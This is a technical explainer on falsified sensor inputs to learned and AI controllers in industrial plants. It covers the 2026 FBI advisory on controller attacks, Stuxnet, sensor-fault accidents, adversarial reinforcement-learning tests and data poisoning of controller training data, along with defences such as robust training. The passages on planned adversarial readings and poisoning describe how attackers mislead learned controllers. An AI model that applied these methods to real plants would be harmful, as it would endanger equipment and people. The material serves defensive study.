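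The FBI's original April text named only controllers made by Rockwell Automation. The July update added Schneider Electric and Siemens, and gave more detail about the harm. Some of the attackers' changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without operators being warned. At one site, the attackers left the logic for downstream functions in place and added instructions that overrode the logic meant to keep the process within safe limits.

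The advisory does not describe falsified sensor inputs or any AI controller. Most of its advice is suited to attacks on programs: taking controllers off the public internet, restricting who can connect to them, checking project files against known good copies, and setting the physical switch that prevents remote changes. The agencies also recommend checking the input and output configuration, which is the only advice that applies to the readings.

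| Case | Display | Controller input | Command or program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Replayed readings | Replayed readings to the legitimate program | Attack code sent harmful commands |
| 2026 attacks in the FBI advisory | Altered data | None described | Altered or deleted control logic |
| Incubator test by Tu and colleagues | False skin temperature | False skin temperature | No direct change |

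The laboratory test is the only one of these in which the false input itself produced the harmful command.

The distinction between displays and inputs is less clear for an AI controller, because operators' screens and a supervisory controller may draw on the same database. An attacker who changes the data there to deceive the operators would also change what the AI controller receives, perhaps without knowing that the controller exists. If the attacker alters only the screen display, the AI controller still receives the true readings.

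### How common are these attacks?

Attacks on industrial controllers do happen. An earlier campaign that began in November 2023 compromised at least 75 devices, according to the FBI advisory, which gives no equivalent total for 2026. Counts of compromised devices do not measure how often someone falsifies a sensor reading.

None of the reviews and incident accounts above describes an attack that misled a deployed AI controller through its sensors. Such an attack could still have happened. Few AI controllers that directly control plant equipment are publicly documented, so there are few sites where anyone could have observed one. An owner might also mistake the effects for wear, hot weather or a badly tuned controller. Stuxnet's creators designed its damage to look like poor reliability. Even an owner who found the cause might not publish it.

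A small calculation shows how much depends on whether people notice. Suppose that attacks strike each controller independently at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, and that a fraction $d$ of them ends up in a public report. Over $n$ controller-years of operation, the chance of seeing no report is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda n d}$$

The probability of seeing no reports drops below 5% when $\lambda n d$ exceeds about 3. So if 100 controller-years passed with no report, and every attack became public, a rate above 3 attacks per 100 controller-years would be hard to believe. If only one attack in ten became public, a rate of up to 30 per 100 controller-years would still be plausible. These values of $n$ and $d$ are invented, and nobody has good estimates of either.

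A better reason to expect few attacks of this kind so far is that they are often the harder way to do damage. An attacker who can rewrite a controller's program does not need to work out which false reading would produce the desired command. Hiding the damage adds more work. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes an estimate that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into concealment. Most of that spending went on an attack whose creators had to build a working set of centrifuges to test it. The same passage includes a warning that later attackers may not accept such constraints, and an attacker who does not mind discovery can avoid most of the expense.

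This argument is strongest where controllers are open to the internet. As owners follow the agencies' advice and lock their control programs, it becomes harder to change a command directly, but a room sensor within anyone's reach or a weather feed from another company remains just as exposed.

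## How does a falsified input differ from model error, a sensor fault or drift?

An operator who finds the server hall at 29 °C cannot tell the cause from the temperature alone. Someone may have falsified the load reading, but a broken meter, a failing fan or a badly trained model could also overheat the hall. Each cause needs a different repair. Retraining the model won't fix a broken meter, and an intruder who can write to the database can still falsify readings after the meter is replaced.

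### Where each error enters

A reading is the sum of four terms:

$$y_t = v_t + n_t + f_t + a_t$$

Here $v_t$ is the true value, $n_t$ is random measurement noise, $f_t$ is the error from a sensor fault and $a_t$ is the error someone adds on purpose. A miscalibrated meter has a constant $f_t$, and a drifting one has an $f_t$ that grows slowly.

Model error comes after the reading, when the controller turns it into a command. Write $\pi(y)$ for the command the controller sends and $\pi^*(y)$ for the command that would be right if the reading were true. The gap between the command sent and the right command for the real conditions then splits in two:

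$$\pi(y) - \pi^*(v) = \underbrace{\pi(y) - \pi^*(y)}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{\pi^*(y) - \pi^*(v)}_{\text{input error}}$$

In the server hall, the controller sent a setpoint of 19 °C, which was correct for the reported load of 60 kW. The true load was 100 kW, which required 15 °C. The model error was therefore zero, and the incorrect input caused the whole 4 K error in the setpoint.

Sensor drift makes the readings wrong, while process drift leaves them accurate but makes the model out of date. Suppose a clogged filter cuts the airflow until every 8 kW, instead of every 10 kW, warms the air by 1 K. At a true load of 80 kW, the controller still sends a setpoint of 17 °C, and the hall settles at 27 °C. A setpoint of 15 °C would have kept it at 25 °C. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity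 agency wrote with eight others, warns that changes to a production process can make an AI model less accurate in this way.

The table compares four cases. It assumes that a neural network has replaced the server hall's simple formula, because the formula would make only the mistake in the second row.

| Case | True load | Reported load | Setpoint sent | Right setpoint for the report | Hall temperature |
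|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct input, wrong decision | 100 kW | 100 kW | 19 °C | 15 °C | 29 °C |
| False input, decision right for it | 100 kW | 60 kW | 19 °C | 19 °C | 29 °C |
| Unfamiliar but true input | 110 kW | 110 kW | 17 °C | 14 °C | 28 °C |
| Adversarial example | 100 kW | 99 kW | 19 °C | 15.1 °C | 29 °C |

An unfamiliar input is one unlike anything in the training data. Here the training data included no loads above 100 kW, so the network's output at 110 kW is an extrapolation and may be wrong. Unfamiliar inputs may also explain the hotel cooling policy's erratic recommendations for fan-coil units. An unfamiliar reading is a reason for caution but poor evidence of falsification, because a heatwave can produce true readings outside the training data, and a false reading of 60 kW can match the normal load on a quiet evening.

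An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to exploit a weakness in a learned model. The best-known examples are photographs with changes too small for a person to notice that make an image classifier name the wrong object. In the table, a change of 1 kW justifies moving the setpoint by 0.1 K, but the network moves it by 4 K. By the formula above, 0.1 K of that is input error and 3.9 K is model error, although the attacker caused both. Ordinary noise could also turn 100 kW into 99 kW, but it would seldom trigger the kind of weakness that an attacker can search for.

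Falsified inputs can shift a setpoint much further than random errors of the same size, even if the model has no abrupt weak spot. Suppose a controller has 50 inputs, and a small error in any one of them shifts the setpoint by 0.1 K up or down. If the errors are random and independent, most of them cancel, and their combined effect is typically about $0.1 \times \sqrt{50} \approx 0.7$ K. If someone chooses all 50 errors to push the same way, they add up to 5 K, although no single reading would look odd.

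### Rerunning the controller on verified readings

Investigators can tell an input error from a model error by giving the controller independently verified readings and checking what setpoint it sends. Suppose the correct setpoint for a server hall at 100 kW is 15 °C. If the log shows 60 kW but a trusted instrument shows 100 kW, and the controller sends 15 °C when given the 100 kW reading, the input was wrong. If the log already showed 100 kW and the controller sent 19 °C, the fault is in the model.

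The rerun can mislead investigators unless they also check whether the original command was right for the logged reading. In the adversarial example, the controller sent 19 °C for a logged reading of 99 kW, which a sound controller would not have done. The rerun alone seems to put all the blame on the meter, because the controller sends 15 °C when it receives the true 100 kW.

To rerun a learned controller, investigators also have to reproduce the software as it was at the time. The hotel policy needs the recent sequence of readings, not just the latest one. For the Trane controller, investigators would need the networks it used that day and a record of which actions were experiments. Otherwise the rerun could give a different command for reasons unrelated to the sensors.

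The verified readings must not come through the same sensor, wiring or database as the suspect ones. Where there is no second meter, operators can estimate the load from temperature and airflow. If the hall is at 29 °C, the supply air is at 19 °C and the airflow is normal, the load must be about 100 kW. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, including the human senses. A technician who feels unusually hot air behind the racks has a rough reading that nobody can change by altering the database.

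### Two accidents without an attacker

A sensor fault can have all the same effects as the falsified meter in the server hall. The Taum Sauk power station in Missouri usually pumped water up to a mountaintop reservoir at night and let it run back through turbines by day. On 14 December 2005, the pumps overfilled the reservoir. Water poured over the wall and broke through the embankment, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. The water flooded a state park and destroyed the superintendent's home.

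Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, investigated the accident as an independent panel for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). They traced the overfilling to the sensors that measured the water level. These sat deep in the reservoir and measured pressure, which software converted into a level on the assumption that the sensors were 1,500 ft above sea level. The plastic pipe that held them came loose and bowed sideways, which pulled them upwards. A sensor that rises by $\delta$ has that much less water above it, so for a true level $L$ it reports

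$$y = L - \delta$$

This is the biased sensor from the ordinary control loop, with $b = -\delta$. Pumps that stop when the reading reaches $r$ do so when the true value is $r + \delta$.

That morning, one pump stopped automatically at a reading of 1,591.6 ft. An operator stopped the other at 1,593.7 ft, just short of its automatic limit. Both actions were right for the reported level. Hendron and colleagues put the highest true level at about 1,597.7 ft, 4 ft (1.2 m) above the second reading and 0.7 ft above the lowest part of the wall. In the rerun test, if the same stopping rules had received the true level, more than 3 ft of wall would have remained above the water.

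In late September, company staff found the water within four inches of the top of the wall and added 0.4 ft to the readings in software. In early October they saw that the pipes had bowed, and lowered the stopping levels by 2 ft. A fixed allowance can correct a constant offset, but these pipes kept moving. The permanent repair was due in spring 2006. Staff of Missouri's utility regulator called the breach "entirely avoidable", according to Water Power Magazine.

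The sensors shared a pipe and rose together, so having several of them did not help. The reservoir also had two backup probes that were meant to stop the pumps when water touched them. FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) found that both were set higher than the lowest part of the wall. A software change also required both probes to stay wet for 60 seconds before the pumps would stop, and the water probably never reached the upper one.

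The Boeing 737 MAX accidents unfolded much faster. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a page from Australia's transport safety bureau (ATSB). The aircraft had an automatic system called MCAS that could push the nose down based on readings from a sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle is too steep, the wing loses lift, and lowering the nose is the right response. In this case, the sensor showed a steep angle when the actual angle was not steep.

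*Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), identifies the faulty sensor as MCAS's only source of data. The aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, but the crew recorded them incompletely and nobody fixed the fault. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* recounts that five months after the Lion Air crash, a similar malfunction brought down another 737 MAX in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

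MCAS had no second reading to check the first against, so its designers relied on the pilots to notice and correct a malfunction. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says the designers assumed pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer, and the investigators concluded that the designers' assumptions about crew response were wrong.

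### Why a residual cannot identify an attacker

A residual is the difference between a reading and the value that a model predicted for it. With $\hat{v}_t$ for the prediction,

$$y_t - \hat{v}_t = (v_t - \hat{v}_t) + n_t + f_t + a_t$$

A residual, the difference between a measured value and the model's prediction, shows only the combined error from all these sources. If a fault and an attack produce the same sequence of errors, they produce the same residuals, and no calculation on the residuals alone can tell them apart.

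In the server hall, the thermometer shows 29 °C and the model predicted 25 °C, so the residual is 4 K. At least four explanations fit exactly. Someone may have falsified the load meter's reading, or the meter may have failed. The load may really be 60 kW, with a failing fan moving so little air that every 6 kW warms it by 1 K. Or the hall may be at 25 °C and its thermometer may read 4 K high. An airflow measurement would test the fan, and a portable thermometer would test the one on the wall. If both pass, the load meter is wrong, but these tests can't show whether it failed or someone falsified its reading.

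The Taum Sauk records contained large residuals too. On the morning before the breach, a pressure gauge in the power station showed the water level 4.2 ft higher than the reservoir's own sensors did. Two days before that reading, both pumps ran for 20 minutes and the reported level rose by 0.17 ft instead of nearly 3 ft. Neither residual was simple to interpret. The gauge was unreliable while the pumps were running, and FERC notes that its disagreement with the reservoir sensors had varied with the water temperature all year. A person who held the level signal nearly constant for those 20 minutes would have left the same trace as a moving pipe.

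Evidence from outside the data stream established the cause. Photographs showed the bowed pipes. Engineers recovered and recalibrated the sensors, and the output of both rose in proportion to pressure. One sensor responded oddly to temperature, but in cold water this would have made the level look too high, the opposite of the observed error. The readings were also most erratic when both pumps ran, as expected if the flow was shaking the pipes.

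Records of who changed what can be just as useful, but at Taum Sauk they were poor. FERC found no formal control over software changes and little documentation of the reasons for them. A mistyped name in the code had cut off one pump from its backup probes, though this had no effect on the day of the failure because that pump had already stopped. The attackers described in the 2026 FBI advisory disabled shutdown logic on purpose, and a program with missing protection looks much the same whether the cause was a mistake or an attack. Login records and dated copies of the program might show which it was.

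In the server hall, an investigator could start by reading the load from the meter's own display. If the display shows 100 kW and the database shows 60 kW, the error arose between the meter and the database, and the search narrows to conversion settings, software faults and accounts that can write to the database. Clean logs would not rule out an attack, however, because someone who warms a sensor with a hairdryer leaves no login record.

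Operators can stop relying on a bad reading before they know whether someone falsified it, but they need to know before they rely on a replacement meter. A new meter fixes a sensor fault, but an intruder may falsify its readings too.

### What intent changes

A sensor fault usually occurs independently of what the plant is doing. Suppose the server hall's load is 60 kW for all but one hour of the week, when it reaches 100 kW. A meter that freezes at 60 kW for one randomly chosen hour has a 1 in 168 chance of hiding the peak, but someone who knows the schedule can falsify the reading during that hour.

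Engineers often add a second sensor because two sensors rarely fail at the same time. If each of two meters is wrong for one hour in 1,000 and their faults are independent, both are wrong at the same time for about one hour in a million. This figure doesn't apply to an attacker who can write to the database where both readings are stored, because the attacker can change both at once. It can also be wrong for ordinary faults if they aren't independent, as with the sensors that shared a pipe at Taum Sauk.

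An attacker can also learn from a failed attempt. If a check catches a sudden jump in the load, the attacker may change the next false reading more slowly, whereas a broken meter keeps failing in the same way. Past fault data are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can get past a check.

For the same reason, a model's average accuracy does not bound the risk. A controller that chooses well for 99.9% of test readings may work very well in ordinary use, but an attacker only needs to find some of the other 0.1%. A bound on the risk has to hold for every possible input, as the server hall's ceiling on the setpoint does.

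An attacker needs knowledge of the plant to choose the worst hour and access to the sensors to coordinate their false readings. But an accidental fault can also affect the one sensor that matters, as happened on Lion Air Flight 610.

### When falsified training data becomes model error

The effects of falsified readings can outlast the falsification if a controller learns from them. Suppose that for several months the server hall's true load was 60 kW, which warmed the air by 6 K, while the stored readings showed 100 kW. A controller trained on this history learns that 100 kW warms the air by 6 K. Later, the readings are accurate again and the load is 100 kW. The controller predicts a rise of 6 K and sets the supply air to 19 °C, which would bring the hall to 25 °C if the prediction were right. The hall reaches 29 °C.

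The rerun test correctly classifies this as model error, because the reading was true and the decision was wrong, but the cause was false readings during training. Over-reporting the load to a working controller only wasted energy, but over-reporting it during training is dangerous because it teaches the controller to cool too little. Nothing seems wrong while the false readings continue, because 19 °C suits the real 60 kW load. The harm begins when they stop. An accidental miscalibration could have the same effect, so repairing a meter can make a controller trained on its old readings unsafe.

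This kind of falsification is called data poisoning. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) shows how severe it can be in theory. In the paper's setup, an engineer who has no model of the plant applies varied inputs, records how the plant's state $x$ responds, and uses the records to design a controller $u = Kx$, where $K$ is a fixed matrix. Before the design step, an attacker alters the recorded states but not the recorded inputs.

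Digge and colleagues prove that the attacker can do this so that *every* controller of this form that would stabilise the plant in the records makes the real plant unstable, meaning that disturbances grow instead of dying away. The attacker needs neither a model of the plant nor knowledge of the engineer's design method. In a simulation of a chemical reactor with four state variables, the design software reported success and predicted a stable loop, but the simulated reactor then diverged. The attack also worked with moderate measurement noise, though more noise required larger alterations.

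The proof depends on strong assumptions: the plant is linear and does not change over time, sensors measure every state variable, and the attacker can read and rewrite the whole record. The alterations must also be large. Below a definite threshold, some controllers designed from the altered data would still work on the real plant. In the simulation, the false states soon grew far beyond the true ones. Digge and colleagues argue that the attack is hard to detect because the altered records are consistent with a possible plant. But the records need not be consistent with this plant, and an engineer who knows roughly what temperatures and pressures a reactor can reach might well reject them. Because the alterations must be large, the result does not contradict Huang and Zhu's earlier bound on the harm from small falsifications, which concerned cost signals.

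*Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies the reverse case, in which a defender deceives an adversary. The adversary watches a plant to learn the most damaging attack on it, and the defender adds an extra input to the plant so that the adversary learns a less damaging one. In simulations of an aircraft, this reduced the damage. The method works whatever learning algorithm the adversary uses, but the defender must know the plant's equations and the adversary's objective. Fotiadis and colleagues add that an adversary could use the same tools to steer a defender's learned controller towards a poor policy, and that this is mathematically the easier problem.

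This case fits the definition of falsified data only loosely, because every reading is true. The plant behaves as the sensors report while the extra input is active, and behaves differently afterwards. Checking the sensors would therefore reveal nothing. The engineer would have to ask whether anything else was acting on the plant during training, such as a second cooling system that somebody later switched off.

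To trace a model error back to poisoned data, investigators can compare the training history with a record the attacker could not have changed, such as the electricity supplier's bills for the servers. They can then retrain on the corrected history. If the new controller sends 15 °C for 100 kW where the old one sent 19 °C, the error came from the data.

CISA advises owners to control where their training data are stored and who can modify them, and to update and validate their models regularly. Updating is the usual remedy for drift, but each update can also train the policy, or a detector that learns what normal readings look like, on false readings. Validation therefore has to use cases whose right answers do not come from the data used for the update. For example, before a new version takes control of the server hall, it should send a setpoint of about 15 °C when tested with a load of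 100 kW and normal airflow.

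## What happens to learned controllers when their inputs are falsified in tests?

Researchers usually test a learned controller in simulation. They let a second program, the adversary, choose false readings within a set limit and measure how much worse the controller performs. Many of these tests use simulated robots, standard exercises in reinforcement learning. A few use batteries, power grids or industrial systems.

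### The state-adversarial model

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) set out the formal model used in much of this work. The model builds on the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning problem, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

The state-adversarial version puts an adversary between the process and the controller. With $x_t$ for the true state, $y_t$ for the reading and $u_t$ for the command, each step runs as follows:

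$$y_t \in B(x_t), \qquad u_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid y_t), \qquad x_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid x_t, u_t)$$

The set $B(x)$ contains every reading that the adversary may present when the true state is $x$. In the server hall, it might contain all load readings within 5 kW of the true load. The adversary cannot alter the process itself, so the next state and the reward depend on the true state and the command.

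A policy's worst case is the lowest expected total reward that any adversary can force on it:

$$\min_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(x_t, u_t, x_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $\nu$ is the adversary's rule for choosing a reading given the true state, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Any claim that a policy is robust depends on the choice of $B$. In the server hall, a bound of 5 kW on the load error allows the hall to be 0.5 K too warm, and a bound of 40 kW allows 4 K. The bound restricts only the size of each error, so a reading may jump from one end of its permitted range to the other at every step, or contradict a nearby thermometer. Some of the worst cases in this model would therefore look odd to an operator.

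### Why a planned sequence does more harm

Suppose the server hall has a tank of chilled water. For four hours on a hot afternoon, the servers give off 100 kW but the chiller can remove only 60 kW, so the tank must absorb the other 40 kW, or 160 kWh in all. The AI controller stores 20 kWh of cooling in the tank during each of eight night hours, provided the reported electricity price is below 11 cents. The true night price is 10 cents, and the adversary can shift the reported price by 2 cents.

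An adversary that sought only the largest immediate rise in the electricity bill would never stop the tank from charging, because an hour without charging uses less electricity. An adversary that planned ahead would report a price of 12 cents all night to keep the tank from charging. The overnight bill would be low, but the tank would be empty the next afternoon and the hall would keep warming for four hours. Skipping one hour of charging would have left the hall short of cooling for only half an hour.

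Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, measured how planning falsified readings over a whole run affects a controller's score. They tested four simulated robots, including HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that earns reward by moving forward. Its policy scored 7,117 with true readings. They then changed each of the policy's 17 inputs by at most 0.15 on the policy's own input scale. Random errors within that bound lowered the score to 5,486. Errors chosen at each step to change the robot's movement as much as possible lowered it to 1,836. Errors planned over the whole run lowered it to −660, because the robot moved backwards.

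Of the three kinds of error, random errors did the least harm on every robot and planned errors did the most. A test that adds random noise to the readings is therefore a poor measure of the harm a deliberate attack could do. The planning adversary had to run the policy many times but did not need access to the policy's internals.

Small changes to a neural network's inputs can have abrupt effects, but Zhang and colleagues found that false inputs can also defeat a policy that has no network. Their policy was a table that listed the best move from each square of a grid containing a target and several traps. When an adversary could report a neighbouring square in place of the true one, it repeatedly sent the agent into a trap. Every move was correct for the reported square, so the harm came entirely from the false input.

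A second policy, which used past readings and moves, reached the target almost every time against the same adversary. A single reading could be wrong by one square, but the sequence helped to show where the agent was. However, the researchers had computed this policy for that particular adversary, which did not adapt to it.

### Tests on energy and industrial systems

The closest of these tests to building control comes from Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained policies to charge and discharge a battery in one simulated home. The simulation, CityLearn, uses recorded data from California and gives the policies 31 inputs, including weather, electricity prices and the battery's charge. The main score is the home's electricity consumption divided by its consumption with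 no learned controller, so a score of 1 means the policy saves nothing. One policy, which chose among 20 fixed rates of charging and discharging, scored 0.88 with true readings.

The adversary could read the policy's internal parameters and alter its inputs. When it tried only to change the policy's choices, it changed about 99% of them, but the score rose just to between 0.91 and 0.93. A slightly different charging rate barely changes a home's consumption. When the adversary instead steered the policy towards the worst available choice at every step, the score reached 3.27, nearly four times its normal value. Those false readings would have been easy to notice, because the temperatures were wrong by several degrees each time.

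Broda-Milian and colleagues then looked for alterations that would be hard to notice. They limited most changes to 3% of a reading's usual range and did not alter the clock or the solar output. The score rose by 0.025 for the policy with 20 fixed rates, and by 0.085 and 0.104 for two policies that could choose any rate. All three had saved about the same amount with true readings, so on these figures even the worst-affected home still used slightly less electricity than with no learned controller.

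An adversary with only a record of the policy's past readings and choices needed to make larger changes. It had to alter readings by about 13% of their range to cancel the savings of the policy with fixed rates, and by 5% or 6% for the other two. Random errors of up to 20% had no significant effect on any of these savings. One home's consumption would not disturb a grid, so an adversary would need to mislead the controllers of many homes or of a very large consumer to do that.

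In the grid experiment by Shereen and colleagues, the learned policy is the adversary, and the controller is conventional. They simulated a 60 Hz grid in which three connected areas exchange power and a controller with integral action adjusts the generators in each area. The adversary knew the grid's equations and the detectors in use, and could see every measurement. It could shift the reported power flows by up to 300 MW from their planned values and the reported frequency by up to 0.36 Hz from 60 Hz.

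When the adversary falsified only the power flow readings, it pushed the true frequency slightly more than 0.4 Hz away from 60 Hz. An adversary that did not try to avoid the detectors caused a deviation of about 0.5 Hz, so staying hidden reduced the harm only a little. When the adversary also falsified the frequency readings, the deviation reached 0.6 Hz, which exceeds the security limit for many applications.

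In *On Deep Reinforcement Learning Security for Industrial Internet of Things* (2021), Liu, Yu and colleagues attacked a learned controller in a simulated industrial system. The study, co-authored with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The adversary watched the system run, inferred what the controller was rewarded for, and used that knowledge to attack it. The attacks became more successful as the control model became more accurate.

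One possible explanation is that controllers that pursue their goal consistently are easier to predict. Liu and colleagues discuss a trade-off between performance and security. In the home battery tests, however, the policy with 20 fixed rates saved as much electricity as the others and lost less under attack, which suggests that the trade-off is not universal.

None of these tests compares a learned controller with a conventional one on the same plant under the same false readings. The home battery study does not compare its policies with a learned controller, and the grid study has no learned controller. *Deep reinforcement learning control approach to mitigating actuator attacks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compares the two types on a simulated satellite and a robot arm, and reports an advantage for the learned controller. But the adversary in that study altered the commands on their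 way to the equipment, not the sensor readings. Accurate feedback can correct a false command, as it did in the battery simulation by Öhrström and colleagues, so the comparison does not show which type copes better with false readings.

These experiments also do not cover chiller plants, chemical processes or waterworks, and none of them uses a language-model agent. Testers of such an agent could easily limit a false load reading to 5 kW, but they would find it much harder to define a small change to a heat map or an occupant's complaint. A language model might detect that the load disagrees with the temperatures, or it might treat both as correct and recommend 19 °C. The results for robots and batteries do not show which outcome is more likely.

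### Training a policy to tolerate false readings

If small changes in the readings barely change a policy's commands, an adversary has little to work with. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* turns this idea into a bound on the lost reward:

$$V(x) - V_{\text{worst}}(x) \;\le\; \alpha \, \max_{x'} \max_{y \in B(x')} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x'),\, \pi(\cdot \mid y)\big)$$

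$V$ is the expected total reward with true readings, $V_{\text{worst}}$ is the expected total reward under the worst adversary, and $D$ measures how much the policy's choices differ between two readings. The constant $\alpha$ depends on $\gamma$ and the size of the rewards. Engineers can use the bound by adding a training penalty when nearby readings lead to very different commands, which makes the policy smoother.

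Smoothing can reduce a controller's energy savings, because the controller saves energy by responding to its readings. The server hall's controller raises its setpoint by 0.1 K for every kilowatt that the reported load falls. Suppose engineers halve this to 0.05 K and keep the setpoint at 15 °C for 100 kW. If the meter reads 60 kW when the true load is 100 kW, the controller sets 17 °C and the hall reaches 27 °C, its limit, instead of 29 °C. But the controller also sets 17 °C when the true load is 60 kW, and the hall is then at 23 °C, which is cooler than it needs to be.

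Adversarial training exposes the policy to false readings while it learns. Early versions used weak adversaries and gave little protection against stronger ones. Zhang and colleagues instead alternated between training an adversary against the current policy and training the policy against that adversary. They also tried adding a memory of past readings and a smoothing penalty. The table gives the scores for HalfCheetah and for Ant, a more complex robot with 111 inputs.

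| Training method | HalfCheetah, true readings | HalfCheetah, worst attack | Ant, true readings | Ant, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,117 | −660 | 5,687 | −872 |
| Earlier adversarial training | 5,241 | 447 | 3,469 | −672 |
| Smoothing | 3,632 | 3,028 | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| Alternating | 5,417 | 2,170 | 4,894 | 33 |
| Alternating, with memory and smoothing | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,359 | 3,765 |

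Smoothing protected HalfCheetah well but halved its normal score. It did not lower the normal scores of the two simpler robots. The combined method protected all four robots best, but it lowered normal scores by about 13% for HalfCheetah and 6% for Ant. Memory did not help by itself. An ordinary HalfCheetah policy with memory fell to −886 under attack, so the policy also needed training on false readings to learn how to use its memory against them.

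These are fairly demanding tests. For each method, the researchers trained 21 policies, attacked them all and reported the one with median robustness. The worst-attack score is the lowest produced by hundreds of adversaries of six kinds, including kinds the policy had not trained against. But every adversary had to keep its changes within the same small bound.

The results for the home battery were less encouraging. Broda-Milian and colleagues found that alternating training almost eliminated the harm from the kind of adversary the policy had trained against, and reduced the harm from other attacks. However, the trained policy used more electricity than the ordinary policy both with true readings and under some of the weaker attacks. The researchers do not generally recommend the method for a home like this one, though they think it could suit a hydroelectric plant or a very large battery.

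Limiting the policy to 20 fixed rates was a simpler defence. It cut the extra consumption from the hard-to-notice attack by about three-quarters, compared with a policy that used the same learning algorithm but could choose any rate. It didn't reduce the normal savings, and the policy was much easier to train. An engineer could similarly limit a setpoint to whole degrees. But the evidence comes from one simulated home, and rounding would not have protected the server hall, where a report of 60 kW leads to a setpoint of exactly 19 °C.

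Robust training has a more basic limit when the false readings are large but plausible. A policy trained for errors of 5 kW has no particular protection against an error of 40 kW. If engineers trained the server hall's policy for 40 kW errors, a meter reading of 60 kW could mean a true load anywhere from 20 to 100 kW. The policy then could not safely choose a setpoint above 17 °C, the same low maximum that an engineer could have set by hand. To choose a higher setpoint safely, the policy would need more evidence about the true load.

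### Learning a state estimate from sensor history

Past readings from several sensors can supply some of that evidence. In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) built a drone controller that estimates the drone's condition from its recent sensor readings and chooses commands from that estimate. In the first stage of training, a neural network called the teacher receives the drone's readings and information that only a simulator can provide: which sensor is under attack, how large the error is and how long it lasts. The teacher condenses this into 20 numbers, and the control policy learns to fly the drone from them. In the second stage, another network, the student, learns to produce the same numbers from only the last 200 sets of readings. After training, the drone flies with the student and the policy.

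Dash and colleagues attacked five sensors on a simulated drone, including the GPS receiver and the gyroscope, which supplies this drone's orientation. They compared ARMOR with an adversarially trained policy and with a hybrid of a learned policy and a conventional controller. ARMOR completed 83% to 94% of its missions, depending on the sensor, and the adversarially trained policy completed 78% to 92%, both without crashing. The hybrid completed only 30% to 62% and crashed in 15% to 60% of its flights.

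The gap widened when small GPS errors built up slowly. ARMOR completed 80.7% of these missions without a crash, against 63.2% for the adversarially trained policy, which crashed in 18.4% of flights. But ARMOR also drifted much further off course under slow errors, by 3.2 m on average compared with 0.1 m under the other GPS attacks. It could still complete missions because the drone only had to end within 5 m of its goal. A plant with a narrow temperature margin might not tolerate a proportionally large deviation from its target.

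ARMOR's biggest advantage was against attacks missing from its training:

| Trained on | Tested on | ARMOR: success / crashes | Adversarial training: success / crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Gyroscope | 60% / 0% | 0% / 60% |
| GPS | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 50% / 10% | 0% / 75% |
| Gyroscope | GPS | 70% / 5% | 5% / 70% |
| Gyroscope | GPS and accelerometer | 55% / 8% | 5% / 80% |

ARMOR's success rate was still well below the 83% or more it achieved when its training covered all the attacks. The comparison with the rival method may also overstate ARMOR's strength. Zhang and colleagues describe the original version of that method as training against an adversary that disturbs the process directly, so it may not represent the best adversarial training against false readings.

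With true readings, ARMOR flew as well as an ordinary learned policy and matched published results for a conventional controller. It also needed about half as many training steps as the adversarially trained policy.

The attacks in these tests followed set patterns, such as a steady drift, an oscillation or random errors. No adversary was trained to plan attacks against ARMOR, unlike in the test where an adversary made HalfCheetah run backwards. ARMOR's scores are therefore weaker evidence of robustness than the worst-attack scores for the simulated robots.

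In a cooling plant, a similar estimator could learn to recognise a load reading that does not fit the measured temperatures. A longer history would not help, though, if someone falsified the load and the hall temperature together to match a quiet evening. Engineers would also need a simulator good enough to produce realistic attacks on the plant. Dash and colleagues tested only one type of drone, in simulation.

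### From simulations to working plant

Most plants respond more slowly than robots. If the server hall takes time to warm up, its temperature $t$ minutes after the load report falls to 60 kW is roughly

$$x(t) = 25 + 4\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ describes how slowly the hall responds. With $\tau$ at 30 minutes, a false report that lasts for one five-minute control step warms the hall by only 0.6 K. If the report stays false, the hall passes 27 °C after about 21 minutes and approaches 29 °C. Thermal inertia therefore protects against brief or rapidly alternating errors, which can be enough to upset a robot, but it only delays the effect of a steady one. Equipment that heats up quickly gets less delay.

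Inertia doesn't protect against a planned sequence of false inputs either, and storage can make the effects worse. The chilled-water tank is useful because a decision made at night still has an effect the next afternoon, but for the same reason, a false night-time price can cause a shortage many hours later.

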